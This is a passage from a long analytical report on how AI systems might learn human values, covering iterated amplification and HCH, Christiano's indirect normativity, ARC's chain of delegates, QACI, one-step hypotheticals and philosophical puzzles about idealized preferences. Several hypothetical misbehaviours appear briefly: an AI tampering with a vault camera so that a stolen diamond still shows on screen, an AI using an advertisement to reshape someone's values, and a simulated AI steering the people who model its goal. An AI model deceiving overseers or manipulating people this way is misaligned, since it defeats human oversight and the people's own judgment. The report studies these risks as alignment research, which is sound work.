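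A critic replied that HCH is "more like an infinite bureaucracy." Each person in it thinks briefly and delegates to others who do the same, so nobody thinks for long, even though the total amount of thinking may be enormous. If so, the comparison with a single long-lived thinker holds only for problems that people can break into small pieces. House hunting is an easy case because safety and price are separate matters that fit into a short report.

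In the exchange, Christiano said that this was what he had in mind, and that if all goes well, one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time, but nobody knows whether all will go well. He added that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one way to define the phrase precisely. He also warned that people tend to assume the long-lived thinker would keep good values. Neither HCH nor a human who somehow lived for 10,000 years is guaranteed to do so.

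Christiano had been bolder about a limited version of HCH. Under his post on HCH, cousin_it asked what a ten-level tree of people could achieve if each person thought for one day and put ten questions to the level below. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could go from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, at least if people could also pass along pointers to information. He admitted that this was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

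The objection is right that a tree has trouble reproducing the skills and habits of thought a person builds up over years. Someone who has studied physics for ten years could not write most of them down for a colleague who has one day to read them. In HCH each person starts fresh and receives the results of earlier work only as text. Adding more people does not necessarily help. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano concedes that a four-year-old with such a machine would still give poor answers about political economy and play terrible chess. He thinks adults are probably past the threshold at which the process starts to work, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and have time to use the answer. In chess, an adult could ask whether each possible move leads to a win, and the copies could ask the same about each reply, until they had worked out perfect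 play.

The lack of long experience also matters for questions of value. Someone who spent a year taking the night bus to work might come to care about the riders' time in a way that no report had made them care. HCH can give H only a description of that year. But it also avoids whatever changes a very long life would make to H's values, which are part of the reason long extrapolations are hard to trust.

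Amplification may not need the comparison to one person thinking for a long time. A participant in the discussion of Cotra's post argued that amplification only requires that a large team of non-experts can match an expert, and that the comparison mainly helps people see why this might be true.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles. In one, a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to an item on the same list, and the task is to find where an item ends up after a given number of moves. To find the result of 20 moves, the program that stands in for H queries M for the item's position after 10 moves, then queries M again for the result of 10 more moves from there. It can look up the effect of a single move directly. The other puzzles involved evaluating a chain of definitions, adding up values that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points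 in a network, and tracing an item to the root of its tree.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks without those answers and was at worst modestly slower, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification called on its teacher, the splitting procedure, only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Splitting a problem is easier to learn than solving it, so they expect some saving on realistic tasks too, though they think those tasks will take far more examples.

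The loop could have failed because M was learning from a target that changed whenever M did, and its early answers were random. Errors built up slightly with depth, since a harder question required several correct subanswers, but they did not overwhelm the training. However, the teacher was a program that always split a puzzle in a sensible way. Every puzzle had one right answer, and none resembled the choice between $8 and $14 for an hour. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments do not show whether humans can break down interesting real tasks.

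### The method in 2025 and 2026

Seven years later, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Since then, developers have adopted the loop mostly without the human, H, while other researchers have tested people on parts of questions without using the loop.

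The versions of amplification without H come from game-playing programs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how the Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by searching ahead for better moves, then training its network to find such moves without the search. After 36 hours, it surpassed the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The paper suggests doing the same with language models, by giving a model more time to reason and then training it to reach the same results without the extra time.

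The company Deep Cogito uses this method. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, it uses extra computing power to find better solutions, then distills the improved reasoning back into the model. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* calls the method a "promising alignment technique for self-improvement." In *SAGE-32B* (2026), which describes a model for using software tools, "distillation and amplification" means that a larger model works through tasks and produces five million examples to train a smaller one.

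These systems replace the H of the original proposal with extra computation or a stronger model. That is harmless in Go, where the rules determine who has won. But a model that only refines its own reasoning about the transit designs will keep whatever value it already assigns to an hour of the riders' time, and no person gets the chance to object.

Work on supervising AI has stayed closer to the original purpose. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the term "amplified oversight" for systematically breaking down a question that is too hard to supervise into questions that people can probably supervise. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having people split up the tasks is hard to scale to complex ones, and proposes training a strong AI to find subtasks that a human-level AI can easily judge. H would then no longer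 choose the subquestions. If the AI never asked whether a low-paid rider's hour should count for less, it would settle that question without anyone noticing.

In two 2026 experiments, an AI split questions into parts and people answered some of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 191 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had little confidence. The model split each question, gave people the parts it was unsure of, and combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on difficult reading comprehension and by 10 on questions that required a web search. It did not rise on detecting deception, where the parts tended not to address what the question was really about.

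In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of 3,957 questions and let Google's Gemini repeatedly split them into parts. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time on their own and 64.5% with this help. On questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while it rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right. The study did not isolate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups, but the pattern is what one would expect if people were adopting Gemini's opinions. On a set of questions about world cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, leaving the person nothing to answer in most sessions.

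Neither experiment trained the model on the combined answers and repeated the process, so they tested at most one round of amplification, with the roles partly reversed. They are still relevant to the claim that H's judgment anchors the result. If H approves whatever the assistants reply, the answer reflects the assistants' judgment, even though a present person approved every step.

The form of the replies can reduce this problem. Jain and colleagues had people check facts with different kinds of AI help. When the AI showed its verdict and its confidence, people relied on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When people with this kind of help decided the cases the AI was unsure about, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. By analogy, an assistant could show H what riders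 pay and the arguments on both sides, and leave H to work out the $14. In the study, though, even the search results and quotations stopped improving accuracy as the fact-checkers gained practice.

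## Designs that use hypothetical people close to real ones

Several designs fall between CEV, which changes the people it consults, and amplification, which leaves them as they are. All of them rely on some counterfactual. Even an AI that predicts whether Fred would like a jazz record, to save him the trouble of answering, relies on what he would say if asked. Few would object to that, but people start to worry when the hypothetical Fred has lived for centuries or knows everything the AI knows.

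A designer can change the person who deliberates, their situation, or only the question they are asked. Changing the situation can also change the person. Someone who spends a century alone in a library will come out a different person, even if nobody edits their mind. The length of the deliberation therefore matters as much as what the designer changes at the start.

### A modeled mind in an idealized environment

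Christiano's 2012 formalization of indirect normativity starts with an ordinary human mind and changes its surroundings. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), outlines the stages:

1. Designers write a mathematical model of one human brain.
2. They specify an environment for the modeled person, which in Christiano's version includes access to powerful resources.
3. The modeled person spends centuries there thinking about what is good.
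4. The AI adopts the utility function that the person settles on, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is.

Nobody has to run this process, because the AI would act on its best estimate of the result. The blog post compares that result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. Christiano wanted to define the utility value just as precisely, with a program that would produce that value if it ran for a very long time. If designers can see that the modeled person would never choose to fill the world with paperclips, an AI as intelligent as they are should see it too. The AI could also learn about the modeled person by watching living people or asking them questions.

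Christiano argued that people who face a possible catastrophe should spend their effort on avoiding it and leave the philosophical work to someone with more time. He also thought that a precise definition, even an inadequate one, would let critics state their objections concretely.

In the notation used earlier for CEV, the 2012 design directly changes only T, the person's time and computing power. The modeled person's beliefs and desires will probably change too, but nobody else decides how. If the person is Fred, no AI reduces his hatred of Steve. He may think it over and stop hating Steve, or brood for a hundred years and hate him more.

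How the designer models the person also affects the outcome. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so a designer might leave it out. But the capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. The designer could let the modeled person feel hunger but make decisions only after a meal, though that too is a choice about what matters in moral thinking. Such small differences might be harmless in a model that runs for an afternoon, but over centuries they could lead to a very different utility function.

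Critics also worried that social pressures inside the environment could become harmful, or that isolation could distort the people there in ways nobody can yet predict. One critic concluded that the process cannot *define* human values, because we can already describe how it might get them wrong. A defender replied that the people inside can describe these failures too, and could quarantine part of the process and examine it from outside. The critic doubted that they would notice every problem, or notice in time, since they might already have altered themselves. Including many different people would add points of view, but it would also bring back the social pressures.

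The modeled people might also want to simulate the AI to see what it would do with a goal they are considering. The simulated AI could then influence them, perhaps toward a goal that is easy to maximize. One participant in the discussion proposed that the process take no input from the AI and not run a copy of it. Christiano expected the people inside to let the AI in eventually, once they were powerful enough to do so safely. Waiting until then protects the early stages, but it relies on the modeled people to judge when they are ready.

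Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* keeps the idealized reflection and changes what the reflecting person has to judge. The two versions are:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be after idealized reflection

U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be after idealized reflection

With U, designers still have to tell the AI how to work out which worlds an action might lead to and how likely each one is. U′ lets the reflecting person settle that too. Christiano thinks U′ may also be easier to define, because actions are "close to home," whereas whole worlds are so large and complicated that we might have to become very different people to evaluate them.

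The reflecting person needs to understand an action's consequences only as well as the AI does. If the AI cannot foresee a side effect, it cannot take it into account, even if an idealized person could foresee it. A little reflection may therefore be enough when an AI with modest abilities is choosing between two bus timetables. This advantage shrinks as the AI improves, because an AI that can foresee the next thousand years needs someone who can evaluate outcomes over that whole period.

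### A chain of delegates

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's 2021 report, replaces the centuries in an artificial environment with a series of people in possible futures. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's plans may be too complicated for its owner to follow, and one plan might tamper with the camera so that a stolen diamond still appears on the screen. The owner needs a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

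Suppose the AI does answer such questions truthfully. People could then reject plans that lose the diamond, but they still could not judge the distant future. They might, for example, need concepts they don't yet have to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. The report proposes to get there by delegation:

1. Today's person asks the AI what would happen to them over the next 24 hours under various actions, and judges the results.
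2. From the possible futures the AI is considering, they choose who should judge what comes next. They can depart from the default, their own near-future self, if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely.
3. That delegate chooses the next one in the same way, and so on.
4. After many steps, the delegates understand enough to have opinions about the far future, and the AI uses those opinions to evaluate its actions today.

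A person today who looks at a prediction of 2030 may not be able to tell whether life is going well then. A person in 2029 can judge better, but today's person needs some reason to trust them. A person in 2028 provides that reason by judging that 2029 is going well, and people in earlier years have vouched for the person in 2028 in the same way. One defender of the scheme admits that this is a bit scary, but considers it no worse than the present situation, in which we all use our own judgment to plan the next year. Each approval covers only a short step, so it does not guarantee that the last person in the chain still cares about what the first one did.

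Having people judge their possible later selves in advance protects against manipulation. In an example from the report, an AI considers showing someone an advertisement that would leave them obsessed with paperclips. If the AI asked afterward, the person would be delighted with the result. But if the person looks at this future beforehand, they can see that something has gone wrong and refuse to delegate to that later self.

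Subtler influences are harder to spot, so the defender suggests that people approve in advance the influences they want, instead of checking every influence for manipulation. For example, they might approve an ordinary day with normal food and conversation. But Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such schemes, has pointed out that people develop their views through social processes in which they also compete with each other. Someone may want to hear their friends' arguments but not arguments that an AI has designed to help those friends win, and it may be hard to approve one without the other.

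Christiano gave several reasons for moving away from the 2012 version. His basic concern was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition of utility. The new scheme depends on easier predictions, since an AI must already predict people to deal with them and predict the future to seek power. A lesser concern was that the earlier definition used hypothetical humans very unlike existing ones, who might reach conclusions that were bad or at least different from ours. The new delegates live in the real world while their AI defends them, although they may hand some decisions to a digital process that involves hypothetical people.

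Ideally, Christiano wanted the delegates to be indistinguishable from real people. They should not be able to tell from their surroundings that they exist only in an AI's reasoning, to help it work out a utility function, whereas the modeled person of 2012 would know this at once.

A questioner pointed out that the delegates may still live in very unlikely futures. Suppose each delegate chooses a future with a one in ten chance. After ten steps, the chain reaches a future with a one in ten billion chance. An AI only needs to predict likely futures to gain power, so it may not be able to predict what people would say in such an unlikely one. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist. He too was afraid of relying on "very alien humans", who would be hard for the AI to reason about and might behave strangely. His answer reduces the problem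 but restricts the choice of delegates, because the wisest person in any possible future may live in one that the AI cannot predict.

The same questioner asked how the AI could get a distant delegate's opinion about what to do today. The delegate is busy with their own life, and an AI that put a copy of them in a virtual room and explained the situation would bring back the self-aware hypothetical people Christiano wanted to avoid. Christiano answered that the AI should ask delegates only what they want from their own future, so they never have to decide whether their whole world was a mistake. If the AI predicts that it could not give them what they want, perhaps because it failed to gather enough resources years earlier, it treats that as a reason to act differently now.

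Christiano doubted that the strong form of this could work. A delegate may grow wiser and realize that something in their past was bad. If they report it, the AI may steer toward a different future in which the delegate never exists, so they have a motive to keep quiet. A real person in 2029 has no such motive, since complaining about 2028 won't undo their life. Making the delegates more like real people in other respects does not remove this difference. Christiano said it was unclear how to handle the problem, which he thought was even worse in many other approaches.

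### A different question for a past user

Another design, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), changes only a question that a person received and leaves the rest of their life unchanged. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed it at the research group Orthogonal and set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. A user receives a question and, after an interval, gives an answer. The AI then works out what the same user would have answered if the question had been different.

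The formal goal refers to the question and answer as pieces of data in the physical world, which *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* describes as blobs of information that causally relate to a human. Designers then don't have to define a human value, or even a diamond, in terms of physics, but they give the user the power to decide what QACI pursues. If the user spent the interval pursuing as many diamonds as possible, QACI would pursue diamonds too.

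*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests also leaving technical problems to the past user, including which decision theory to use and how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* links the method to CEV and to long reflection. If one answer can become part of the next question, many short intervals could add up to a long deliberation. As in HCH, the user would start each interval afresh, with only the written results of earlier ones.

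People often object that no AI could run all the necessary simulations. *The formal goal is a pointer* replies that designers only need to point at human values firmly enough, because a self-improving AI will eventually build a very good model of them. This may be true of a very capable AI, but it does not resolve Christiano's concern about his own 2012 definition, that an AI might become powerful before it could reason well about such an abstract goal.

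### Short imagined questions

Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* uses hypothetical situations closer to ordinary life. People have only a few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea isn't thinking about their politics or taste in music, but could say something about either if a friend asked. The proposed AI would estimate what people would think in response to many such prompts and use these judgments as evidence of what they value.

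A prompt can be a question, an email, or something on a television in the background. It makes the person imagine some states of the world and judge one better than another. Suppose that in state S, X and Y are having an affair while A wrongly believes that Y is seeing Z. In state S′, A knows the truth. Armstrong represents the judgment with a number, J, whose sign shows which state the person prefers and whose size shows how strongly:

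J(S, S′) = −J(S′, S)

If a positive number means that the state listed first is better, someone who values honesty would give J(S, S′) a negative value. Only the person's thought counts, so they don't have to say anything. A commenter objected that people might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to contradict the equation. Armstrong regards such preferences as conditional on the circumstances. The commenter accepted this as an improvement but still doubted that human minds contain anything as definite as J.

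Armstrong requires each prompt to be short and the first the person receives within a short period, such as a week. A long series of questions chosen by the AI could change the person's values. By asking about one topic after another, the AI might lead someone to almost any view and then report that view as theirs. Armstrong wants an answer as close as possible to the person's unvarnished first reaction.

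One-step hypotheticals use this kind of prompt in a new way, to raise problems the person has never considered. For example, the AI might predict what someone would say if explorers found a tribe of living Neanderthals and a friend asked whether the tribe should have human rights. Armstrong calls this "the very first tentative step of CEV." The AI doesn't imagine the person as any smarter than they are.

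Answers to one-step hypotheticals will often conflict. Suppose an AI predicts that Fred would say no if a friend asked him this morning whether hatred is ever a good reason to kill. In a separate prediction, the friend asks about Steve first, and Fred says that Steve must die to protect others. Both answers count as first reactions. CEV would then model a Fred with less hatred, but the one-step method leaves the conflict in place. Armstrong treats resolving such contradictions as a separate problem.

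Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, shows how an AI might resolve conflicts between a person's hypothetical answers. The person puts a price on a small violin in many imagined conversations, and the average is about 5.5. The prices differ between morning, midday and evening, and they also change when someone accurately describes the violin as handmade. The AI could give extra weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them. It could also ask which time of day best represents the person, or whether they really prefer handmade things or just like the word. Armstrong says the person's meta-preferences, which are close to what this report calls meta-values, are highly relevant to these choices.

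The AI could ask the real person only once or twice before the questions changed their attitude to the violin. Unless it has a good model of the person's brain, it has to learn general patterns from other purchases, such as a tendency to offer more in the evening, and apply them to the one price the person gave. A researcher could test those patterns on new objects, even though nobody can observe the full set of imagined answers.

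A commenter named tailcalled questioned whether the later answers are the tainted ones. We usually expect people's opinions to become more valid as they think longer. Someone who names a price, remembers what violins cost, and corrects it has probably improved their answer. Armstrong's limit would exclude that correction along with any change of mind the AI had engineered. It is reasonable to lose such corrections to keep the AI's influence small, but first reactions are then a better record of what people are like now than of what they would want after thinking.

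The designs go roughly from the largest change to the smallest. Amplification comes last if we consider the form engineers can run rather than its ideal form, HCH.

| Design | Who deliberates | What changes | For how long | What someone could check against a real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | Extrapolated humanity | The people, including their knowledge and traits | No fixed limit | Simple cases, such as telling Fred where the diamond is |
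| Christiano's 2012 formalization | One modeled human | The situation at first, and the person over time | Centuries | Whether the model and the person give similar answers over a few hours or days |
| ARC's chain of delegates | Today's person, then delegates in possible futures | The situation, and the person as they grow older | Short steps, as many as needed | Predictions about the next day, if that day comes about |
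| QACI | A user at a past moment | The question the user received | One interval, possibly repeated | Answers to similar questions now, but not the past interval itself |
| One-step hypotheticals | A present person | The question, including new problems | A brief reaction | One or two first reactions per topic |
| Amplification | A present person with AI assistants | The help the person gets | One small task at a time | The person's answer to any single task |

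## Whether the hypothetical people are well defined

A prediction about Fred's first reaction to a question is easy to check, because Fred exists and someone can ask him. Predictions about a much-improved Fred are harder to check, and there may be nothing for them to get right. For CEV, the worry can take the form of an argument:

1. CEV's output is what a certain hypothetical person would want.
2. There is an answer to what that person would want only if the idealizing clauses fit exactly one person, or several who agree.
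3. The clauses fit many possible people, and these people disagree.
4. CEV's output is therefore indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles what the AI should do.

CEV extrapolates a whole population, but the argument is easier to follow for one person, and more people only add more candidates. If the conclusion is right, the AI's problem is worse than not knowing where the diamond is, which it could fix by opening the boxes. A better brain scan won't help if there is no fact about what an improved Fred would want.

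### What the improved person wants for the actual one

It would help Fred if someone told him where the diamond is. A Fred who already knew would not want to be told. If Fred's volition were what the informed Fred wants for himself, it would leave out the help that the actual Fred most needs.

Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, a name that comes from Shope's *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Someone commits it by defining a statement in terms of what would happen under a certain condition, while overlooking that making the condition true can change whether the statement is true. One of Shope's targets is Roderick Firth, who defined moral statements by the reactions of an ideal observer.

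The fallacy can also arise when idealizing a person changes their character. In a standard example, a squash player has just lost and is furious. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands with his opponent, but if the actual player tries this, he will hit her. Likewise, a Fred without hatred could safely have dinner with Steve, but it doesn't follow that the actual Fred should.

Peter Railton's account of a person's good avoids the mistake by making the improved self an adviser. According to Shemmer (2011) in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, the account holds that something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. Southwood, who adapts the idea to theories of the social contract, credits a similar "advice model" to Michael Smith. On this account, the rational squash player advises the actual one to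 leave the court, and the informed Fred wants somebody to tell the actual Fred about box B. CEV needs the same reading, and part of it already fits, because Yudkowsky wants our distant future selves to be able to warn us that we will regret something.

But Shemmer argues that my informed self, as my adviser, cannot want me to want something if wanting it would be irrational for me, and that I must have some rational way of coming to want it. What he can recommend therefore depends on what information he could reliably convey to me. This is a problem for wishes at long distance, which Yudkowsky defines as incomprehensible to the present person. A distant Fred who values cheesecake for reasons he can't explain could not reasonably want today's Fred to value it. The AI might protect the cheesecakes anyway, but it would then be acting on the distant Fred's own wish, not on anything he could recommend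 to today's Fred.

With this correction, the first premise is sound. It doesn't reduce the number of possible advisers, though, and they may give different advice.

### Ties between possible Freds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known theories of counterfactuals. Both use *possible worlds*, complete ways things could have been. To find out whether C would be true if A were, we check whether C is true in the worlds most similar to ours where A is true. In the worlds most like ours where Fred knows where the diamond is, he still wants it, so he asks for box B.

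The theories differ over cases where two changes to the facts are tied for smallest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains the dispute with an example that Lewis borrowed from W. V. Quine. Bizet was a French composer and Verdi an Italian one. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither change seems smaller than the other. In a passage that Rieger quotes, Quine used the example to ask whether a coherent theory of counterfactual statements was possible.

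Lewis allows several worlds to be equally similar to ours, and he counts a "would" statement as true only if it holds in all of them. On his view, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian if he and Verdi had been compatriots, and false that Verdi would have been French, though each might have been. Stalnaker holds that only one world can be the most similar, but that our notion of similarity is too vague to determine which. Bizet is Italian on one way of making the notion precise, and Verdi is French on another. It is therefore definitely true that one of the two "would" statements is true, but neither is definitely true.

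Something similar can happen with the "knew more" clause. Suppose a city offers to build a road from Fred's village to a hospital, across his people's hunting ground. Fred has no opinion yet. Here are four candidates who each know one true thing that he doesn't, and are otherwise as much like him as possible:

- Fred 1 knows how many children the hospital would save.
- Fred 2 knows what a doctor can do for a broken leg.
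- Fred 3 knows that the game would return to the hunting ground within a few years.
- Fred 4 knows that three neighboring villages emptied after roads reached them.

The first three want the road and Fred 4 doesn't. If all four are equally similar to the actual Fred, the two theories give these results:

| Statement | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| If Fred knew more, he would want the road | False, because of Fred 4 | Indeterminate |
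| If Fred knew more, he would not want the road | False, because of the other three | Indeterminate |
| One of the two statements above is true | False | True |
| If Fred knew more, he might want the road | True | Acceptable, since we can't rule it out |
| If Fred knew more, he would want his children to live (all four do) | True | True |

On Lewis's theory, it is false that Fred would want the road, but it doesn't follow that he would want there to be no road. An AI has to avoid that inference, even though it sounds fine in ordinary English. For example, if someone denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom, you conclude that you would die. An AI that reasoned this way about the road would block it because of one Fred out of four.

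On Stalnaker's theory, one might use the odds to say how likely Fred would be to want the road. If nobody ever flips a fair coin, most people still say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if flipped. This supports Stalnaker's view, because the figure is hard to explain if "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an urn with 90 gold coins that win a prize and 10 silver coins that lose. On a view like Stalnaker's, one can say it is 90% likely that John would win if he drew a gold or silver coin. By the same reasoning, it would be 75% likely that Fred would want the road.

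Coins in an urn each have the same chance because of how people draw them, but nothing gives each hypothetical Fred the same chance. Someone could replace Fred 4 with three Freds who each know about one of the empty villages. The candidates would then split three to three, and the likelihood would fall to 50%, even though nothing about the actual Fred or the road had changed. Yudkowsky's measure of spread makes good sense for a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, because tomorrow you will either want one or not, but no event will show whether the percentage for a tie between hypothetical people was reasonable.

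There may still be a hidden fact about what Fred would want. *Illusions of Commutativity* (Todd, Rabern and Schwarz) explains that Stalnaker's principle implies a fact about how any unflipped coin would have landed. It reports that this assumption has become more popular because linguistic evidence appears to support it. *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?* (Shaffer, 2016) argues that the limits of what we know can explain the tie, without supposing that the statements are vague. If either view extends to Fred, the second premise is too strong, because there could be an answer even when the candidates look tied. But an AI could not use an answer that nothing in Fred's brain or surroundings reveals.

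### How much "more" is

Lewis has another puzzle that bears on CEV. He asks how long a one-inch line would be if it were longer than an inch. However little we add, adding half as much would change the world less, so no length makes the world most similar to the actual one. Stalnaker replies that in most contexts such tiny differences don't count toward similarity.

If we take "knew more" literally, the Fred who knows more but is otherwise most similar to the actual Fred has learned something trivial, such as the number of pebbles outside his door. He still asks for box A. Yudkowsky obviously means knowledge that matters to the choice. Everyone can see what that is in the diamond case, but in the road case all four candidates have learned something that matters. Somebody has to decide which differences count, and the clause includes no rule for deciding.

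Giving Fred all four facts removes the tie between these candidates, and it may also settle the question, since the return of the game might make up for the risk of emptying the village. But there will be a fifth fact and a sixth. To avoid an arbitrary list, a designer might give Fred all the relevant information there is.

### Whether one person could know everything relevant

Philosophers discussed this proposal well before CEV. On a *full-information account*, as Norlin (1995) summarizes it in a review of a paper by Connie Rosati, a person's good is roughly what she would choose for herself if she fully grasped, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the lives open to her. The motive is much the same as Yudkowsky's. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, though getting what she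 wants would not be good for her because, unknown to her, they are incompatible and the marriage would fail.

Yet Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. The pseudonymous writer gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, because it may also count against CEV. Suppose an adviser has to compare Fred's life as a hunter with his possible life as a surgeon in a distant city. There are three ways for the adviser to learn what the two lives are like:

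- **From descriptions.** The adviser lives neither life and reads about both. But some experiences may contain information that a person can get only by having them.
- **By living one after the other.** The adviser spends forty years as a hunter and then becomes a surgeon, remembering everything. He now knows too much to act as an ordinary surgeon would, so he isn't living the life he is supposed to judge.
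- **By living each with amnesia.** The adviser forgets the hunter's life before starting the surgeon's. He can now live both lives as they would really be, but the judgments he makes at different times may conflict, and he needs some way to combine them.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also questions whether a person could survey all her possible lives from a single point of view. How a life feels depends on who is living it, which is a problem for the common assumption that we could evaluate our options if we had enough information about all of them at once. A shy man can find out what parties are like for someone outgoing by becoming outgoing, but then he no longer feels the relief of an evening alone. He could remember that relief, but he would be judging the quiet life as the outgoing man he has become.

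Sobel's deeper point, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that the limits that idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. A hunter might treasure his brother's visits because they are rare and he doesn't know if there will be another. An adviser who remembers thousands of lives has seen every visit and knows which one is the last. It is hard to say whether the adviser understands the hunter's feelings better or has lost the ability to share them.

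Other philosophers have defended the idea. According to gwern's survey of the replies, Gerald Beaulieu argues that a person with enough memory could appreciate different viewpoints, and Anton Tupa argues that the adviser can judge a life from facts about it, without living it. Stephen Campbell accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. He suggests that the adviser compare lives two at a time, and he points out that people manage with rough comparisons even between ice cream flavors.

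gwern thinks the weak point is the assumption that the adviser must never be wrong. By that standard, he argues, every serious moral theory fails. Suppose a bomb goes off if a certain computer program ever stops running. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, so an agent with any moral theory might make a mistake about the bomb. If the adviser may make mistakes, each of the three methods becomes usable again. But this reply covers only errors about something that has an answer. It doesn't help if the judgments of the hunter and the surgeon conflict and there is no correct way to combine them.

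A commenter on gwern's post objected that comparing lives is often easy. If Alice spends a day reading a good book and angry baboons beat Bob up all day, Alice's day is better. gwern replied that people can also tell that some simple programs stop, but nobody can do this for all programs. Both points are correct, and CEV can rely on easy comparisons like the commenter's, since establishing that Fred doesn't want to be attacked by baboons doesn't require a complete ranking of possible lives.

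Murphy suggests that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape objections like Sobel's and Rosati's. The 2004 wording of CEV, "knew more," sets a modest requirement. It describes people who could exist, but too many different people fit it. Arbital's later wording, in which people know everything the AI knows, leaves much less room for them to differ in which facts they know, but it requires the kind of adviser that Sobel and Rosati doubt anyone could be.

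### A brain the size of a galaxy

One philosopher who has leaned toward defining value by idealized judgment tries to imagine his own fully informed self. An ordinary brain could not hold the information, so he imagines a being with an optimally efficient brain the size of a galaxy, and calls it galaxy Joe. This being shows him its ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce among tiny mirrored machines. It can't explain to him why this is good, beyond saying that it's a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands, but galaxy Joe tells him that would be an enormous mistake.

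Human values are mixed up with habits, beliefs and ways of thinking, so Joe can't isolate his values and compare them with galaxy Joe's. If his brain stored values separately, as a programmer might store an AI's goal in a file, engineers could enlarge his memory and intelligence without changing his values, and he could check whether galaxy Joe still shared them. As it is, galaxy Joe may have discovered something Joe would be very sorry to miss, or may simply have become a different creature with different tastes.

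Asking which of them is right doesn't settle it either. A comment on *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch's comparison with a watch. We have reason to keep fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct, and new batteries wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if Joe's good is whatever his idealized self wants, there is no separate truth about his good that could show one way of idealizing him to be better than another.

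The same philosopher then asks what a dog would value if it had full information, and what a rock would. We can ask such questions, just as we can ask whether you would be rotten if you were an egg, but it seems strange to give the answers any authority. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would not consult a galaxy-sized brain that used to be the dog. A rock has no wishes, so whoever designed its idealized version would decide everything that version wanted. A dog wants food, company and an end to its pain, but we can infer little from those wishes about art or government.

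A useful test is how much of the result depends on where the process began. If engineers could start with Fido, another dog or a rock and end up with the same wishes each time, Fido's own character would have made no difference. People have much more to contribute than dogs do, including views about fairness and about what kind of person to become. How much those views shape the result depends on how big the change is, and galaxy Joe may be as different from Joe as Joe is from a dog.

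The test creates a problem for CEV, which looks for wishes that many extrapolated people share. Suppose Fred and his neighbor want exactly the same things after a million years of idealization. They may have found good reasons to agree, or the process may have replaced what was distinctive about each of them with something else. Their agreement would look the same in both cases, so someone has to examine the steps that led to it.

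### Describing the process

This suggests specifying how Fred changes, not only the state he should reach. Far fewer possible versions of Fred fit "Fred spent a year with this teacher, starting tomorrow, and studied these subjects" than fit "Fred knew more". In Lewis's and Stalnaker's terms, a more detailed condition leaves fewer worlds that are equally similar to the actual one. Christiano's 2012 design specifies the process as fully as possible, since it relies on a program, and a deterministic program that eventually stops has exactly one output.

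Specifying a process also makes the dog and rock cases less mysterious. A rock can't be taught anything. A dog can learn some things, but to turn it into a galaxy-sized brain, engineers would mostly have to add abilities rather than teach it, and they would have to choose which abilities to add.

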